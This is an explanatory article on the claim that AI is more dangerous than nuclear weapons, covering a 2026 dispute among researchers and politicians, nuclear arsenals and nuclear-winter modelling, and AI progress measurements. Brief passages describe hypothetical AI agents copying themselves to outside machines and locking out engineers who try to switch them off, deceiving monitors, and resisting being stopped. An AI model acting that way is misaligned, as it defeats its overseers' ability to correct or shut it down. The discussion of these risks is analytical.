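# Is AI More Dangerous than Nuclear Weapons? The Claim, the Evidence and the Dispute over Attention

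## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, recognising images and planning. Since at least 2014, some technologists have said that AI is, or will become, more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which nine states now hold and which the United States used on two Japanese cities in 1945. For about a decade, the argument was mostly among people who worked on AI or wrote about it. In September 2026, company researchers, senators and the president of the United States began to quarrel about it publicly, and they did not all mean the same thing by the claim.

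### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and none exists yet. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, possibly faster than people can follow. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

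A day later, Coxon compared AI with nuclear weapons. "We know how to control nuclear weapons," he told Fox News, in remarks that NDTV (2026) reprinted. "We don't yet know how to control AI."

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making that decision alone. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in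 OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend) at Anthropic, responded publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also called the risk from current models "low", NDTV reported. Hubinger's window runs to 2036, whereas Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", then about four years away. Coxon did not give a probability.

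On 15 September, a week after the resignation, a CBS News interviewer asked Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons. Sanders replied that the potential danger of AI "is probably greater than nuclear weapons", according to Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls*. He had already announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He wanted prison terms of up to 20 years for people who broke it, and he told CBS that the nuclear analogy applied to the penalties too.

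On 14 September, the day before Sanders spoke, President Donald Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. In another post that day, reproduced in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters on the Tuesday that Trump had meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

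Hubinger could agree with that sentence, since somebody who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10% thinks humanity is much more likely to survive the decade. Trump's word "hoax" goes further than Johnson's explanation of it, because a hoax requires somebody who knows the story is false. That doesn't seem to fit Coxon, who left his shares behind, or Hubinger, who endorsed him while still on the payroll. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made nearly the opposite accusation when he called the same fears "a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Members of a cult believe what they preach, so Trump and Sankar cannot both be right about the same people, although both could be right that the danger is not real.

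The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether the claim is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety resignation or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg explains the difference partly by timing, since by September 2026 most Americans had turned against the building of data centres and were receptive to criticism of the industry. He also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a belief, true or false, more plausible because they keep encountering it, whatever the evidence for it.

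### Twelve years of the comparison

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the comparison in August 2014. In a post on Twitter, now X, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and urged great care with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes". This was eight years before ChatGPT was released, and he was talking about machines that nobody had built.

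On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the prevention of human extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories put AI in the same class as nuclear war but did not rank the two. The Washington Post's headline described the risk as "on par with nukes", which is a slightly different claim. Some critics immediately objected that talk of extinction would distract from harms AI was already causing.

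Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also signed the statement, but six weeks later he used the nuclear comparison differently. In a calming essay, he wrote that AI's future was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think", as Henshall (2023) reported in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*. He used nuclear weapons as an encouraging example of a danger that people had learned to manage. Societies had responded to cars with speed limits and drunk-driving laws, he wrote, and the nonproliferation regime, for all its faults, "has prevented the all-out nuclear war that my generation was so afraid of" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

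By January 2026 Gates was warning that AI in the wrong hands could serve as a bioterrorism weapon on the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports. In late August he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words and told the New York Times that AI was "the most dangerous tool ever invented". *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* (Weise) gives two reasons for the change in his view. The first was that AI had improved far beyond his expectations. Gates named three moments in his life when a technology had stunned him. The latest was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was in a meaningful sense a better programmer than he was. The second was that the industry had passed milestones it had once said would call for more caution, such as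 AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for bioweapons.

Gates used stronger language in September. He told NBC that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Bill Gates' big AI warning*. On 29 September, on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, he called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near". Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reported the interview, in which Gates also said that AI had crossed danger thresholds in cyberattack and biology early in the year. The Danish newspaper B.T. ran its story that day under a headline that translates as "Makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". Panduro (2026), in *Bill Gates med ny advarsel*, put no quotation marks around those words, so they are best read as the newspaper's wording, not Gates's.

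Gates had meanwhile begun to contrast nuclear weapons with AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, he told a radio interviewer in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), so they have plenty of people who understand them, but with AI the federal government is "really playing catch-up". He still treats nuclear controls as a partial model. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), his August essay asks for an international organisation with elements of nuclear inspections and of aviation regulation. He also admits there that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but does not expect one.

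### The terms

Much of the confusion comes from the word "dangerous", which people use for several distinct quantities.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Whether a cold or a house fire is the bigger risk depends on how one weighs the cold's higher likelihood against the fire's greater severity. The simplest way is to multiply the two, so expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths, even though 99 times out of 100 nobody dies.

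An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid could cause extinction, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a permanent loss of prospects. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending it, and forecasters often set the threshold at 10% of all people within five years. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of people, far below that threshold. Gates's billion deaths, roughly 12% of the world's population, would exceed it and leave more than seven billion people alive.

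People often blur that distinction when they quote a p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people can therefore give the same number but mean different outcomes.

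Those who fear an AI catastrophe describe two main routes to it. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a small group might design a pathogen with a model's help and then release it. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, a company might tell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal) to keep a service running no matter what. The agent might then do things nobody at the company wanted, such as copying itself to machines the company does not own and locking out the engineers who try to switch it off.

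### Five readings of one sentence

A person who says that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons could be asserting any of the following:

- The worst that AI could do is worse than the worst that nuclear weapons could do.
- An AI disaster is more likely than a nuclear one.
- AI has the higher expected deaths.
- AI is harder to control or contain.
- AI does more harm today.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and the speakers of 2026 were not all defending the same one. Coxon's remark to Fox News is about an AI system that nobody can control. Gates's remark to NBC is about how much destruction AI makes possible when it does exactly what a murderer wants. He went on to say there had "never been a weapon as powerful" as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools".

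If engineers could make every AI system do precisely what its user asks, most of the fear in Coxon's sentence would go, but Gates's would remain, because the terrorist could be the user. The compulsory safeguards and monitoring that Gates proposes would hamper the terrorist if they covered every model, but they might do very little about a superintelligent system that could deceive its monitors.

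Gates, Coxon and Sanders all rank the danger of AI with or above that of nuclear weapons, but their claims differ, and so do their remedies. Gates told NBC that his safeguards would mean "a little bit of overhead for the industry, but not a dramatic slowing". Coxon thinks that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Sanders would forbid anyone to build one.

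It would be unfair to read Coxon as writing only about control. He also wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which sounds like a judgement of the total danger, combining likelihood and severity, though he gave no figures. People often switch between readings like this, on AI and other subjects, and it usually does no harm until somebody tries to refute what they said.

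The word "control" is also ambiguous. Controlling nuclear weapons can mean using locks, codes and chains of command to make sure that no warhead goes off without an order, or using treaties and inspections to limit who has warheads. Coxon's contrast is clearest in the first sense, because a bomb has no aims or plans and so will not look for a way around its locks. In 2023 Gates was praising treaties, which are control in the second sense. His complaint to NPR in 2026 was that officials lack expertise, which could be true even if the technology were perfectly obedient.

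A claim about the worst case doesn't depend on how likely that case is. An asteroid that would kill everyone is more dangerous than road traffic in this sense, but governments don't move their road-safety budgets to asteroid defence because of it. So a person can accept that AI's worst case is extinction and that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and still think nuclear weapons are the more urgent problem.

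Direct comparisons of likelihood are scarce. Hubinger's estimate covers only AI, and he gave no figure for nuclear war over the same ten years, so the estimate does not by itself show that AI disaster is more likely than nuclear war. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, does compare the two. He calls any number a wild guess, but Axios quoted him as saying that an AI doomsday is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His view does not contradict Coxon on control or, strictly speaking, the claim about expected deaths.

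If Hubinger's 10% is right, AI's expected deaths over the decade are 830 million, since about 8.3 billion people are alive. A nuclear war that killed one billion people would need a probability of 83% over the same decade to match that, and one that killed five billion would need about 17%. AI can therefore have far more expected deaths even if nuclear war is more likely. But if the probability for AI is 0.1%, its expected deaths drop to 8.3 million, fewer than the 10 million from a 1% chance of the billion-death war. The comparison depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Expected deaths also leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, which some people consider the worst part of extinction.

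Hardly anyone in the dispute claimed that AI does more harm today than nuclear weapons. That claim is less absurd than it sounds, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while people use AI for fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks every day, so AI might well have more recent victims. But Musk, Coxon and Sanders were talking about the future. Musk wrote "potentially", and Coxon wrote, "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything." Sanders spoke of "potential danger", and in his speech on 15 September he warned that people might lose control of an AI more intelligent than they are, and that the results could be catastrophic. Gulf News described his comparison as a warning about the future, not a claim that today's AI has the destructive capability of a nuclear arsenal.

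The conditional claim "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it will be more dangerous than nuclear weapons" is hard to dispute because it could be true even if nobody ever builds one. Hubinger's figure is a stronger claim because it already includes the chance that such systems never arrive, or arrive too late to matter within his ten years. Someone who rejects his figure may think that superintelligence is far off or that people will be able to control it, and the word "hoax" does not distinguish between these views.

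Most of those making the claim are talking about future AI. Gates is the main exception. He told Klein that small groups using "the latest AI tools" can now design a new pathogen, something only states could do before. The deaths he has in mind have not happened, but he says the ability to cause them already exists. Hubinger's "low" for current models does not contradict him, because Hubinger was answering a question about systems that disobey, and a system can help someone make a pathogen without disobeying anyone. Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That is good evidence against an AI takeover this year, but not against Gates's claim, which depends on what a few people can do with a current model and a laboratory.

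## How dangerous are nuclear weapons?

Any claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons needs some measure of how dangerous nuclear weapons are. Analysts can count warheads fairly well. They know much less about how many people a nuclear war would kill, and even less about how likely one is.

### Warheads and treaties

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed on missiles or at air bases. Of these, 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, ready for launch at short notice, and nearly all of those were Russian or American. The Federation of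 American Scientists (2026) gives the same overall total and a slightly lower figure of 3,912 deployed warheads.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. But the number of usable warheads is now rising slowly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China, with around 620, is adding them faster than any other country.

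For 15 years a treaty called New START limited the long-range arsenals of the United States and Russia. Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia offered to stay within the limits if the United States did the same, but President Trump turned the offer down, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China. Kimball, whose organisation campaigns for disarmament, says no negotiations are under way with either country.

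Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence their governments had already endorsed in 2022, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable. China has always rejected three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. That is true and would stay true for some time, because SIPRI estimates that 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile.

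Some Cold War arrangements remain in place after the treaty's end. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a nuclear risk reduction centre around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that its defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. These arrangements make a misunderstanding less likely but do not limit the number of weapons.

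### From fire to famine

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the dead in the two cities by the end of that year run from about 110,000 to about 210,000. The range is wide partly because nobody knew exactly how many people were in either city at the time. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT (15 kilotons). Many of today's warheads are several times as powerful.

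Estimates of how many people a modern nuclear war would kill can come only from models. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the ways humanity could die out, Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Most of them would starve, far from any explosion, because fires started by the weapons would change the weather, an effect that scientists in the 1980s named nuclear winter.

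The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes how a nuclear detonation can put soot into the stratosphere. A warhead's flash can start fires kilometres away, and the blast knocks down buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If a city holds enough fuel and the weather allows, the fires merge into a firestorm, and a strong column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years because it is above the weather and the air there mixes little between heights.

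Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which makes them rise further. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way and travelled round the world for months. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in Xia's scenarios.

Soot overhead reduces the sunlight that reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Crops ripen late or die of cold, especially in the northern countries that grow much of the world's grain. Exporting countries then keep their food at home, and people in importing countries go hungry.

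Xia's team, led from Rutgers University, modeled how six amounts of soot from hypothetical nuclear wars would affect climate, crops and fisheries. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and warheads also fall on China.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
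|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

World production of the main crops falls by 7% in the mildest case, by up to half with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% with 150 million tonnes. Even a 7% fall would be worse than any since records began in 1961.

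The famine figures depend heavily on how people respond. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop, that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country would share out its food to keep as many people alive as possible. The halt in trade matters most in the smaller wars. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world would still grow enough for everybody to eat normally, so the 255 million deaths in the first row result from the halt in trade. Even with 47 million tonnes, there would be enough if people also ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. In the largest war, there would be too little food however people shared it.

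The largest modeled war also assumes that 4,400 warheads hit cities. That is more than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear states have deployed, so the two sides would have to bring weapons out of storage while under attack. The National Academies committee's largest scenario used 2,000 warheads, and the committee thought a state was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The estimate of 5 billion deaths is therefore better read as the top of the range than as the middle. The estimate of 2 billion assumes only 250 weapons, but it depends on the soot rising.

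### How much soot would rise?

The main scientific dispute is whether it would. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a working paper from Nagasaki University, traces the disagreement to how each side estimates the soot and what kind of fire each expects in a crowded city. One side is made up of researchers at universities and civilian laboratories, including Alan Robock of Rutgers, who also worked on Xia's study. The other is a team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons.

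*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) modelled a war that Robock's group had proposed, in which India and Pakistan each set off fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier studies had started with 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos team instead simulated the fireball and the fire, then fed the results into a climate model. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above the part of the atmosphere where weather occurs, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter. When the team started the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they found effects on temperature and rainfall similar to those in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about the effects of soot at that height but disagree about how much of it the fires would lift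 there.

Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner's team reported further runs with a range of fuel loads, and defended the wind speed and the simulation's length. They accepted that the heat from cloud formation needed more research. They agreed that no firestorm had formed in their simulation, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

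A firestorm would lift the soot, so a simulation without one will leave most of it low in the atmosphere. Whether such a simulation is right depends on how Mumbai or Karachi would burn, and the bombings of 1945 are limited evidence. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki, by most accounts, did not, and both had far more wooden houses than a modern South Asian city centre. Reisner's argument about concrete also applies less well to the wood-framed suburbs of North America. His result is a serious reason to doubt the first row of the table, but a much weaker reason to doubt the last, where the warheads are far more numerous and nearly seven times as powerful.

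Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have split along the same institutional line since the 1980s, when Carl Sagan campaigned publicly on nuclear winter and Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory called him a "propagandizer". Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, since a war that froze the attacker's own farmland would make a first strike pointless. He is openly critical of the laboratories but grants that Robock's side was not politically neutral either. A physicist's employer may help predict their position, but it is not evidence of how high soot rises.

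The National Academies committee did not decide between the competing studies. It ran no models of its own, and its terms excluded radioactive fallout, so its review is not a full account of the harm. It found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how societies would react. It recommended that modellers run the same scenarios side by side, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

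Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. The review of extinction risks concludes that it "appears unlikely to bring about extinction directly", and in Xia's worst case about a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would survive. In that model Australia could still feed itself, largely because its wheat would not suffer much, and New Zealand would also be only mildly affected. But survivors could lose much of what makes recovery possible, such as industry, medicine and working governments. A permanent collapse would count as an existential risk even if a billion people survived, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is. The worst-case war would kill far more than 10% of humanity, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Every war in the table from the second row down would also pass that threshold if the soot rose as Xia's team assumed.

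### How likely is a nuclear war?

The probability of full-scale nuclear war is often put at 1% a year. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (2019), a paper on whether people could eat maple leaves after a catastrophe, cites two quantitative models that give about that figure. The figure is second-hand but a reasonable starting point. If the chance were 1% every year, it would come to nearly 10% over a decade and slightly more than half by 2100.

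The simplest evidence is the historical record. Rival states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in those 77 years. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only 2%, so a figure that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record is consistent with both of these lower figures, even though they differ by a factor of ten. It may also understate the risk, because after a large enough war there would be fewer people, or none, left to study the record.

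Near misses provide some evidence about the danger. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine. His superiors might have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing. Analysts can therefore disagree about whether luck prevented a war or the first of several safeguards worked. The odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are also disputed. President Kennedy is said to have put them at between one in three and even, and some historians think that was much too high.

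Models of accidental war break the event into steps. An analyst estimates how often a serious false alarm occurs, how likely it is to come during a crisis, when leaders are ready to believe it, and how likely they then are to launch before they find the mistake. Multiplying these gives a yearly probability. If there is one serious false alarm every ten years, a one-in-ten chance that it comes during a crisis, and a one-in-ten chance that leaders then launch, the probability is 0.1% a year. If both chances are one in three instead, it is about 1.1%. Analysts can estimate the first number from records of false alarms, but the last is close to a guess, since no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. These models also leave out deliberate war and conventional wars that turn nuclear.

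The third method is a forecasting study, in which specialists and practised forecasters give probabilities, often see each other's reasons, and revise their answers. They can consider factors that a formula misses, such as the end of New START or the state of relations over Taiwan. But researchers can check a forecaster's record only on settled questions, which are mostly about ordinary events over a year or two. Skill at such questions may not carry over to something that has never happened.

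Forecasts of nuclear war also depend on the period they cover and what they count as nuclear war. A 5% chance over 20 years is about a quarter of a percent a year. "Nuclear war" can mean one detonation, ten million deaths or the use of whole arsenals, so two studies can give very different probabilities without contradicting each other.

Combining probability and death toll into a single figure compounds the uncertainty in each. If the largest war in Xia's table has a probability of 0.1% a year and causes no famine, the expected deaths are about 360,000 a year. At 1% a year, with the famine, they are 57 million a year, roughly 160 times as many. Road accidents kill a little over a million people a year, so nuclear war could kill fewer people than traffic, on average, or many times more, depending on assumptions that informed people still dispute.

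### What keeps the danger in check

Governments have some control over the risk, largely because of the physics of making a bomb. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. Enriching uranium that far takes an industrial plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from spent fuel. North Korea, a poor country that has put a large part of its resources into the effort, first tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI thinks that it may now have assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. The supply of material limits how fast a country can build weapons, and outsiders can estimate the size of a secret arsenal by working out how much material the country could have made.

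Large plants and missile bases are also hard to hide. Even a research institute such as SIPRI can report that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in its north and is finishing 30 silos in the mountains of the east. Rivals can therefore see a build-up in time to respond, though they may respond with a build-up of their own.

Deterrence works between governments that already have nuclear weapons. A state that fires a nuclear missile can expect one back, so leaders who want to survive have a strong reason not to fire first. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is mixed evidence for this. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, which deterrence was supposed to prevent, but both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence does not prevent a launch caused by a false alarm. Keeping some 2,100 warheads ready to launch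 discourages a surprise attack, but it also leaves a leader only minutes to check whether a warning is real.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the states with nuclear weapons promised to move towards disarmament. North Korea left the treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In May 2026 the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed document, and Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, called the outcome a blow to that bargain.

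New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which officers visited the other country's bases and checked how many warheads a chosen missile carried. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Satellite images can still be used to count silos, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries, and SIPRI expects that both Russia and the United States may soon put more warheads on their missiles.

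## Could AI escape human control, as a bomb cannot?

A bomb has no goals, so it will not look for a way around its locks. It can't copy itself or design a better bomb. Even its chain reaction lasts only about a millionth of a second, because the explosion scatters the uranium or plutonium that sustains it.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can be copied like any other computer file, though the largest models need expensive machines to run on. Models already help build their successors. OpenAI's president estimated in May 2026 that AI had written 80% of the company's code, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). It is harder to say whether an AI system has goals, and much of the argument about losing control of AI depends on the answer.

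### The argument

The strongest version has four steps:

1. Companies may soon build a superintelligence.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, or check that it has them.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals has reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped, almost whatever those goals are.
4. Human defences might not hold against it.

If all four are true, people could lose control of AI for good, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. For humans to go extinct, the system would also have to kill people, either because they might interfere with it or because it took over the land and energy they need to survive.

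In this argument, a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, although it feels nothing when it loses. The argument doesn't assume that the system is conscious or hates anyone.

The argument fails if any one of its steps is false, but most objections only make a step less likely. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would still give all four together a one in sixteen chance of being true.

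### How soon might AI outdo people?

The best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in programming, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate what it calls the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

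In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). Progress has since sped up. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year. If that continued, models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

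Critics doubt that the measure means much. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objected that the tasks were unlike real work, since all of them could be scored automatically and few required using a limited resource sparingly. He also objected that METR had timed a small and biased sample of its own peers. METR acknowledged most of these limits. In January it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimates for the rest.

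The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

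Companies' own records give a less dramatic picture of AI at work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models efficiently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Benchmark estimates at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

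Naam's numbers are a good reason not to take "27 hours" to mean that an AI can do 27 hours of an employee's work. They are a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

AI models have been weakest at tasks whose answers cannot be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But METR rated the newest designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers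 can therefore train a model on millions of attempts.

#### AI that improves AI

Most people who expect superintelligence soon expect AI to speed up its own development. The Decoder describes full recursive self-improvement as a system that designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved this but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models released in July reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

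Partial self-improvement might still lead to very rapid progress. Suppose that AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and that the better AI then helps researchers enough that each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The doublings would take 12, 8.4, 5.9 months and so on, and would never total more than 40 months, however many there were. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but AI would have changed enormously by then. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, because easy discoveries run out faster than AI can speed up the search, progress slows. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is therefore not enough to tell which will happen.

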